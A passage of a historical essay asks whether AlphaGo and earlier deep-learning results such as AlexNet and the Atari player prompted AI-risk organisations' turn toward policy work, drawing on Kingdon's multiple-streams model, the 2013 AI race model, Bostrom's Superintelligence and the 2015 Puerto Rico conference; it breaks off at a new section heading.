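# AlphaGo, public deep-learning milestones and the turn of AI-risk groups toward policy

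## The milestones, the groups and the competing explanations

Between about 2014 and 2018, a few small organisations that worried about catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to work on policy. Until then they had focused mostly on philosophy and on technical safety, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Now they also hired people and paid others to study governments, companies and relations between states.

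The same years brought a series of publicised results in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The most famous came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. These results coincided closely with the AI-risk groups' turn toward policy, but judging whether one caused the other requires knowing who knew what, and when.

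### ImageNet and Atari

A milestone here means a publicised AI result that outsiders can grasp, such as winning a contest or beating a champion. The earliest relevant one came from image recognition. From 2010, the organisers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the label.

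In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which was close to the previous year's winning rate. The other leading entries relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand, while AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels. It had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers trained it on 1.2 million images, using two graphics cards for five or six days. The 15.3% figure came from averaging the predictions of several such networks. Little of this was new in principle, but specialists were impressed by how well an old method worked with enough data and computing power.

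DeepMind then took the same type of network from recognising things to doing them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on video games from the Atari 2600 console. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, here changes in the game score, and nobody shows it the right answer. The network took in the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and turned grey. For each possible action it produced one number, an estimate Q of the total future score if the player took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Training nudged each estimate towards a target:

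Q(s, a) → r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the recent screen history, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is any action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The program corrected each guess using a slightly better-informed guess made one step later. Earlier attempts to do this with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are so alike. The DeepMind team stored a million recent frames and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay.

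The program used the same design and settings for all seven games, and it beat every earlier method on six and a human expert on three. These results appeared in a December 2013 preprint, whose likely readers were other researchers. *Nature* gave the wider public a chance to learn of the work in February 2015, when it published a larger version. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that the program now outperformed previous machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

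### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go is hard for computers because it has too many possible games to search them all. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reduced the search with two kinds of network, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions.

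DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make winning play more likely. Without looking ahead, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Finally, the team trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. They used 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game tended to memorise the result.

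A method called Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs already used, tied the networks together. AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it picked the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), with u(s, a) proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average result of that move in the simulations so far, P the policy network's probability for it, and N the number of times the search had already tried it. The program therefore began with moves that looked natural to a strong human and drifted towards moves that turned out well. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by mixing the value network's verdict with the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game. An equal mix worked best. After all the simulations it played the move that it had visited most often. Oddly, the network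 that imitated humans served the search better than the stronger network from self-play, presumably, the team thought, because humans consider a wider spread of promising moves.

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), by a lecturer who teaches the system at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as fairly standard pieces combined at very large scale with a lot of careful engineering. DeepMind instead emphasized the contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue used an evaluation function that people had written by hand, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned from play through general-purpose methods. Both descriptions are fair. Researchers who had followed AlexNet and the Atari work could see AlphaGo as a continuation of that progress, but the champion's loss surprised people who hadn't, because machines had been expected to take years longer to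 master Go.

### The public steps

DeepMind tested AlphaGo in private before announcing it. From 5 to 9 October 2015, the program played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the referee, Manning, recalled having to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would explain the job. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional whose comments on the game records appear in Manning's report, found the program impressive but doubted that it was strong enough for the world's top players.

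The result stayed secret until *Nature* released the paper on 27 January 2016, ahead of the issue dated 28 January, so nothing outsiders wrote about AI policy in those sixteen weeks could have been a response to it. According to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that many researchers had expected such a win to take another five or ten years. The paper gives the figure as "at least a decade". Both estimates came from DeepMind, which had the most to gain from a large surprise, so they are weak evidence of what experts expected.

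AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and Hassabis (2016) reported the match game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the first three games and with them the match. Lee won the fourth after a brilliant 78th move, and AlphaGo won the fifth, making the final score 4–1. AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game startled the commentators. The program estimated that a human would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, put the match's audience at over 200 million people.

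In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On the last day, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that it would play no more matches. On 18 October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented a version that used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself, and after three days it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It also merged the policy and value networks into one and dropped the fast playouts. For anyone already worried about AI, this was arguably the more striking result, though it had no human opponent and no comparable television coverage.

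### The AI-risk groups and their policy turn

Five organisations make up most of this history, under the collective name of AI-risk groups:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, grew out of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In the 2010s it worked mainly on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about AI to a general readership. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.
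- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, dates from 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It studies several threats to humanity, AI among them.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others set up near Boston in 2014, organises conferences and open letters and makes grants.
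- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a funder. It came out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and gives away mostly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

Tallinn's name appears twice in that list, and the groups also read each other's drafts, shared donors and went to the same meetings. The fact that five of them said the same thing in the same year is therefore much weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

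The policy turn is the growth, from roughly 2014 to 2018, in these groups' research, funding and hiring aimed at governments, institutions and international relations. People in the field first called the subject AI strategy and later AI governance. The turn includes research agendas on how states might compete over AI, grants and jobs for policy research, and the founding of policy centres. Work on making a particular algorithm safer does not count, even if the researchers hope governments will one day require it.

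The word "growth" is important in that definition because a single 2008 essay recommending an international treaty would show that the idea existed, but not that anyone had decided to fund it. Much of the disagreement about AlphaGo's role comes from conflating the two, so that one person dates the turn from the first idea and another from the first serious funding.

### Focusing events and Kingdon's three streams

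AlphaGo might have been what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that raises an issue on the public or government agenda. The term goes back to John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is about why the US government takes up some issues and ignores others.

Kingdon's answer was that three streams have to meet. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, the problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and proposed solutions, and the political stream covers current political conditions. The three usually run separately. Occasionally a policy window opens, often briefly, and people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use it to attach their favoured solution to a problem that has just become pressing.

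A solution can therefore be older than the problem. Kingdon built on work by Cohen, March and Olsen, who described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Modern users of the model have reduced it to a testable claim, which Zohlnhöfer and Herweg quote in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, that a change of agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to join and an entrepreneur pushes for it. On that view, a Go match could move a government only if somebody had a proposal ready and the politics were favourable.

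It is unclear whether AlphaGo was a focusing event. Birkland (2018), a leading scholar of the subject, argues that Kingdon's original concept was too broad, and that most later writers have kept only the idea of a sudden, unpredictable event that pushes other business aside. The Lee Sedol match only partly fits this description, because everyone knew the date in advance, though few expected the score. Birkland's own older definition also requires that the event do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come. The match hurt nobody, and viewers could see future harm in the result only if they already accepted some argument about where AI was heading. A minister could have watched the same games and worried about losing an industry to Google without accepting any such argument. AlphaGo may therefore have worked much more readily as a focusing event for economic competition than for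 catastrophic risk.

Other researchers have applied Kingdon's model to AI, with mixed results for focusing events. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, reviewed 63 US federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events or problem indicators that stressed social and ethical concerns.

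Kingdon's model also needs some care here, since he wrote about governments and the policy turn happened inside charities and university institutes. In his scheme the AI-risk groups are would-be policy entrepreneurs, and a window in government does not explain why they had prepared proposals. The groups taking up policy and governments becoming interested are two events, and each needs its own date. Critics have also complained that users of the framework tell stories with it instead of testing hypotheses. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg think scholars now have the tools to do better, but the danger is obvious with a match as dramatic as the one in Seoul, so it is safer to write down what each explanation implies before looking at the record.

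### Four explanations

The trigger explanation holds that without AlphaGo's win, AI-risk groups would have turned toward policy later, in another form or not at all. The reasoning would be that the win came years ahead of expectations, so people shortened their timelines, meaning their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and policy suddenly looked urgent because laws and treaties take so long to make. This is a strong claim, and showing that policy work grew after March 2016 is not enough to establish it. If the work was already growing at the same rate in 2015, AlphaGo is not needed to explain the growth.

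Under the prior-argument explanation, the groups had concluded that policy mattered before any of these results. They reasoned that if a sufficiently capable AI would be hard to control, and if rival developers would be tempted to cut corners in a race, then governments matter regardless of how well AI plays Go. This conclusion spread through books and meetings. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because people had made such arguments for a decade or more without developing much of a policy programme. A defender therefore has to name something else that changed around 2014. Bostrom's book and the arrival of wealthy donors are two candidates.

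The competing early-results explanation fills that gap with AlexNet and the Atari player. People near the research could see that neural networks were improving quickly without watching a televised match, and they could have changed their plans in 2013 or 2014. Because *Superintelligence* and the new donors arrived at almost the same time, dates alone can barely distinguish this explanation from the previous one. Telling them apart requires looking at the reasons people gave at the time.

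The audience explanation is that AlphaGo changed who listened and who applied for jobs, but not the groups' agenda. It is the closest to Kingdon's account, in which solutions already exist when a policy window opens. It is also the hardest to refute, because it fits both early writings and a later surge of interest. It is useful only if it predicts a difference between generations: people in the field before 2016 should not have changed their priorities because of the match, and a fair number of those who came afterwards should mention it.

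| Explanation | Dated writings | Testimony | Grants | Government papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Little on policy before 27 January 2016, then a sharp rise, with Go among the stated reasons | People already in the field say that the match changed their plans | New policy grants from spring 2016, with write-ups that mention Go | Officials begin work after March 2016 and give the match as a reason |
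| Prior argument | Policy proposals from before 2012, with much the same content later | People credit books, conversations and meetings | Dates follow donors' wealth and available staff, with no cluster around milestones | Any ideas taken from the groups match their older writings |
| Early results | A change of emphasis in 2013–2015, with references to image recognition or Atari | People close to the research name those results | Policy money before 2016, with deep learning as a reason | Deep learning in general, with Go as one example among several |
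| Audience | The same agenda before and after the match, for more readers | Veterans date their commitment to before 2016, and newcomers mention the match | The same topics, with more applicants and larger sums after 2016 | Go in the introductions and speeches, with proposals from older work |

Different explanations can be right for different people and institutions. The match might have prompted a ministry to act but not a philosopher in Oxford, and the reasons can differ from one institute to another.

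The four columns also differ in reliability. Writings from the time are the best guide to what people thought, since a match in 2016 could not have influenced what someone wrote in 2014. Later testimony is weaker because someone looking back from 2020 may date a change of mind to AlphaGo when it took three years. Officials cite famous events partly because their readers have heard of them, so a mention of Go in a strategy paper is weak evidence of influence unless the timing also fits. Grants have the firmest dates, but they lag furthest behind the thinking that led to them. A funder that announced a policy grant in June 2016 had probably been talking to the recipient since the previous year, when the games against Fan Hui were still secret.

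## What AI-risk groups wrote about policy before 2016

If the prior-argument explanation is right, AI-risk groups should have been writing about policy before AlphaGo became public, and ideally before AlexNet. They began doing so in 2009, but it is less clear how much a few papers and one book prove about an organisation's priorities.

### Arms control, 2009 to 2011

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed an existing debate about regulating AI. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors, and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI development and allow more time for safety. Opponents replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation.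 Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

In April 2011, an extended abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared AI with nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman was then working with the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The two worried that after an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. They thought this was a greater military danger than robot soldiers, because a state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years between rival states have a precedent.

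The other big difference was the risk of accidents. The danger of nuclear weapons lies mostly in their use, while an AI project might cause a catastrophe during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk to everyone. Shulman and Armstrong feared that they wouldn't, since the winner would get most of the benefits while the whole world shared the risk.

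Both differences give states more reason to agree on AI than they had on nuclear weapons, but an agreement would also be harder to enforce. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because ordinary AI progress is so useful. They preferred agreements that would prevent a race, allow slower and more careful development, and share the benefits. They suggested that early AI systems might even help to enforce the rules.

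This is recognisably policy work, and deep learning did not influence it. The 2011 text doesn't mention neural networks, and it mostly cites philosophers, futurists and writers on catastrophic risk. It came out about a year and a half before AlexNet's win and two years after Shulman's paper.

### The race model of 2013

The 2011 abstract also announced a mathematical model of a risky AI race, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in October 2013. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

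c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Scoring each team c + (1 − s) instead would add 1 to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The winner's AI works with probability s, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

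Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the stronger team's lead Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of building an AI that works. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the weaker team values that outcome at 1 − e. It has no reason to overtake as long as

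s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

s = lead / enmity

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 0.6. The weaker team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety below 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team would have overtaken, because it could have had almost 0.4 by doing so and only 0.3 by losing.

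Doubling the lead to 0.4 would reduce the risk to 0.2, while raising the enmity to 1 with the lead still at 0.2 would increase it to 0.8. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions, even though both then lose everything. A team that restored its own precautions would only lose the race to the other team, whose AI would fail anyway.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own, and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Every team then picks the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n), up to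 a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

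Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research in 2013 was close to that condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. They did not discuss milestones, but a publicised milestone gives every competitor some information about who is ahead and which methods work. In their model, AlphaGo could therefore have made a race more dangerous even if it changed no one's mind about policy.

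Armstrong and colleagues give only brief practical advice. Trust between nations, shared technology and common aims would lower enmity, and mergers would reduce the number of teams. Teams might also agree to take more precautions than they would at the model's equilibrium, and funders could favour kinds of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Armstrong and colleagues hoped that the model would help with "planning and regulating" AI and other disruptive technologies. The paper's seven references date from 1965 to 2012, and none reports a deep-learning result. When the paper came out, AlexNet was a year old and the Atari preprint was still two months away, but the model had been planned before either appeared.

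Miles Brundage, then a science-policy researcher at Arizona State University, criticised the race model in March 2015 in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and questioned its assumption that more safety means less capability. Customers might reward careful companies, many researchers might care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, the model is wrong to subtract safety, s, from the score. Another participant replied that the cases worth working on are those where incentives are bad, so helpful incentives elsewhere change little. This is a fair defence of studying races, but it does not show that the AI industry resembles the one in the model.

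Brundage also wanted research on how AI development interacts with national security and market competition. A year before the Lee Sedol match, he called for "a strategic analysis of AI governance", using the term that later became the name of the field.

### Policy in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) included the race model in a much wider discussion of what governments, companies and donors could do. Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" for machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence in general. Most of the book covers what such a machine might do and how people might control it, and the policy material is mainly in the last two chapters.

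Bostrom first answered the objection that trying to steer technology is futile because someone else will do any research that one country refuses to fund. He noted that scientists almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding. He granted that every important technology will eventually arrive if research continues, but argued that it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funders can influence all of these. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk, a principle he called differential technological development.

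The remaining question was whether superintelligence itself should come sooner or later. Bostrom distinguished between state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up for as long as the world remains in some condition, and step risks, which come with a transition. The creation of superintelligence might be a step risk, whose size depends mainly on how well people have prepared. Delaying it by a decade while state risks are low would add little danger and might allow much more preparation. Bostrom also gave reasons for wanting it sooner. A safe superintelligence could protect the world from other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, so it would be better for it to arrive before them. People alive now also have a selfish reason to hurry, because almost all of them will otherwise be dead within a century.

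Bostrom considered forms of collaboration ranging from rival research teams pooling their efforts to a joint project of many states. The usual models for a joint project are CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the International Space Station, but a superintelligence project would need far more secrecy. The scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. Bostrom doubted that the necessary security was attainable in 2014.

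For the time being, Bostrom proposed a much more modest step, a moral norm he called the common good principle, under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by adopting a "windfall clause", a promise to share with everybody any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. States could promise the same for any national income above 90% of the world's total. Such promises cost almost nothing to make because hardly anyone expects to have to keep them. Bostrom imagined that they would begin as voluntary commitments and later become law and treaty.

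Bostrom argued for starting early because nobody yet knew who would win. A state or company unsure of its position may want the insurance of an agreement to share, but one that is well ahead has little to gain from it. He also thought a formal worldwide arrangement would be hard to reach until many more people recognised the prospect of superintelligence. This comes close to the audience explanation, two years in advance. In Kingdon's terms, Bostrom had put a proposal into the policy stream and judged that the political stream was not ready for it.

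Bostrom recommended two immediate priorities. The first was strategic analysis, meaning a search for considerations that could change the overall direction of the effort. The second was "capacity-building", which included developing a network of well-informed donors and recruiting people who cared about safety. The policy turn began in roughly this way, with grants, hiring and a subject called AI strategy, which is strong evidence for the prior-argument explanation.

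One of Bostrom's recommendations, however, supports the explanation that AlphaGo triggered the turn toward policy. In 2014, he proposed that AI researchers promise to increase their safety efforts if superintelligence began to look more imminent. Under that plan, visible progress is a good reason to do more, so an event in 2016 could prompt a response that Bostrom had worked out two years earlier. Someone could therefore accept every date in this history and still argue that AlphaGo was the signal.

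The book also contains a forecast for Go. Bostrom noted that by 2012 the Zen series of programs had reached the rank of 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur, and that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out. The forecast is better evidence of surprise than DeepMind's own estimates, because Bostrom wrote it down beforehand. He also had ties to the field, and in his acknowledgments he thanks Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders. Still, the forecast was a simple extrapolation with an explicit "if", so it is weak evidence of how firmly he believed it.

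There is evidence for one part of the trigger explanation, since the Go result came years earlier than a leading figure in the field had projected. But the explanation still lacks a link from that surprise to the case for policy, because Bostrom had taken care not to rest his argument on dates. In the preface he denied assuming that the world was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and said only that superintelligence was somewhat likely this century. Someone who accepted that argument didn't need to see a Go match to worry about a race, though the match might have changed their view of whether to begin immediately or in ten years.

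Deep learning plays no visible part in the book's survey of the state of the art, whose main text mentions neither AlexNet nor the Atari player. Bostrom instead described speech recognition based on hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, along with spam filters, stock trading and face recognition at borders. The Atari preprint may have come too late for a book published in mid-2014, but AlexNet did not. This counts against the idea that early deep-learning results led Bostrom to policy, though he could have been impressed by them and still left them out so that the book would not date quickly.

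At least one person trained in policy soon came to the subject through the book. Brundage (2015), then at a centre for science policy at Arizona State, reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The journal received the first version on 4 September 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. This single review is not evidence of wide interest among policy researchers.

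### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet members of the AI-risk groups and specialists in economics, law and ethics. The organisers wanted to agree on research that would help keep AI beneficial. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy later named Bostrom's book and the conference as influences on his interest in AI risk.

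The same month, the institute published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Hassabis. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the FHI researcher Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote a longer document that accompanied it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

Unlike the earlier work, the letter gives recent progress in AI as the reason why research on its benefits and dangers had become timely. It lists successes in speech recognition, machine translation, image classification (the task on which AlexNet had made its name) and other tasks. The conference therefore fits the early-results explanation better than *Superintelligence* does. But the organisers were seeking signatures from AI researchers, who were more likely to respond to an account of their own field's success than to talk of an intelligence explosion, so the reasons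 given in the letter may not be the ones that led the organisers to write it.

The letter called for research rather than legislation. In the law and ethics section of the priorities document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked who should be liable when a self-driving car causes an accident, whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and how AI's ability to interpret surveillance data would affect privacy. They also asked which policies in general were worth studying and how to judge them, including whether anyone could verify compliance and whether a government could enforce the rules without stifling useful technology. Shulman and Armstrong had raised the same problems of verification and enforcement four years earlier, but about treaties between rival powers. In Puerto Rico, these problems became part of a research agenda that legal scholars could work on without believing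 in superintelligence.

Brundage took the number and standing of the signatories as a sign that many AI researchers might genuinely care about safety. If they did, the teams in the race model were more selfish than real teams would be. But signing a letter requires no sacrifice, and the model is about what people do when safety means giving up the lead.

### A small and abstract literature

These writings are few and short. The race paper is eight pages long, the 2011 text is an outline for a fuller paper, and the section on collaboration in *Superintelligence* fills about nine of the book's 260 pages. A government official who had read all of them would have found almost nothing to act on right away. Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom treated "states" as interchangeable players in a game and did not address their proposals to any particular ministry or parliament. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark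 came closer to practical law but wrote for researchers.

Readers complained about the abstraction at the time. In the reading group's discussion of Bostrom's international project, a software developer wrote that it sounded like the kind of large, scattered project that runs late and produces bad code. The developer suspected that Bostrom had reasoned too much from first principles and talked too little to people with practical experience, and suggested instead that a single expert team do the work and outside teams check it for flaws. Bostrom had evidently discussed his idea little with the people who would have to carry it out.

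The same reading guide lists open questions, some inspired by a longer list from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. One is what happens when one country restricts a technology and others invest in it. Others are whether major governments would monitor, shut down or nationalise a serious project to build artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people across most tasks, and how much warning policymakers would have. These questions could have occupied a policy institute for years, but in March 2015 the guide suggested them as projects for any interested reader of an online forum.

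This weakens the prior-argument explanation. Organisations spend money and staff time on their priorities, so a list of questions for volunteers suggests that policy was a fairly low one. Bostrom at least had a reason for not approaching governments, since he thought formal agreements were premature. But that does not explain why so few people were doing the strategic analysis he considered urgent.

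Publication dates show that the AI-risk groups did not get the idea of arms control, international projects or rules for AI research from the AlphaGo match. The match may still have been a trigger in the sense that it moved people and money towards these existing ideas, but publication dates can't test that. The absence of deep learning from a bibliography is also limited evidence that a writer wasn't following the field, since philosophers tend to cite other philosophers whatever else they follow.

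MIRI is the best example of a group that considered policy years before working on it. Shulman was working with the institute when he wrote about arms control in 2009. A MIRI survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), reviewed proposals for society as a whole alongside methods for constraining AI systems or designing them to be safe. Yet MIRI had narrowed its programme to mathematics in 2013, and the research agenda it published at the end of 2014 was about problems such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI did not create its Technical Governance Team until the 2020s. That team now works on regulation and on ways to shut down dangerous AI development if there is broad international agreement to do so.

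MIRI therefore had the arguments for policy early and saw every milestone, including AlphaGo, but its programme stayed technical throughout the policy turn. FHI, working from much the same arguments, turned to policy. In July 2015, three months before Fan Hui played AlphaGo, FHI and Cambridge won funding for a joint centre on AI policy.

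## What ImageNet and Atari results changed between 2012 and 2015

By 2014 AI-risk groups had proposals for arms control and international projects, but very few people worked on them. If the early-results explanation is right, AlexNet and the Atari player changed that by persuading donors to pay for policy work. Technology companies' quick reaction to these results is well documented. It is harder to show that the results persuaded donors, because several of them were already worried about AI.

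### The market for deep-learning researchers

Within months of AlexNet's win, Google had bought its creators' company. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had incorporated DNNresearch, which had three employees and no products, in 2012. That December they put it up for sale from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, as Metz (2021) recounted in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid. Google paid $44 million, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, a summary that draws on Metz's book. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*, which mentioned the team's recent leap in object recognition.

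The link between ImageNet and corporate spending on AI is documented. Facebook announced an AI laboratory in 2013, and Baidu opened one in Silicon Valley. Large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

Companies did not need to worry about catastrophe to make these acquisitions. Hinton's university expected his research to improve speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding, which were ordinary reasons for Google to want it. But the acquisitions gathered many of the best researchers into a few companies, which soon alarmed people already thinking about who would control advanced AI.

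### The DeepMind sale and its ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the month after the Atari preprint appeared. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, according to Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, so the talks began before the preprint was public. Google may have seen the Atari work privately during the talks, though that is an inference. Hodson put the price at $600 million and Fortune (2023) at $500 million.

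*Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots* relayed a report at the time by the news site The Information that DeepMind had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The board would make rules for Google's use of the technology. Five years later, Hodson described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that the two companies had signed in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if DeepMind ever created any. One source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board, which would make it a poor check on DeepMind. The companies had not published the members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. There is decent evidence that the board existed, but the claims about its powers depend on anonymous sources.

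The agreement shows that worries about AGI affected a large business deal two years before AlphaGo became public. But it was a private arrangement about who could use a technology, and it gave governments no role. DeepMind's three founders may not have agreed on the danger. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, later told an audience that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", as quoted in Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*.

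### Investors who were worried already

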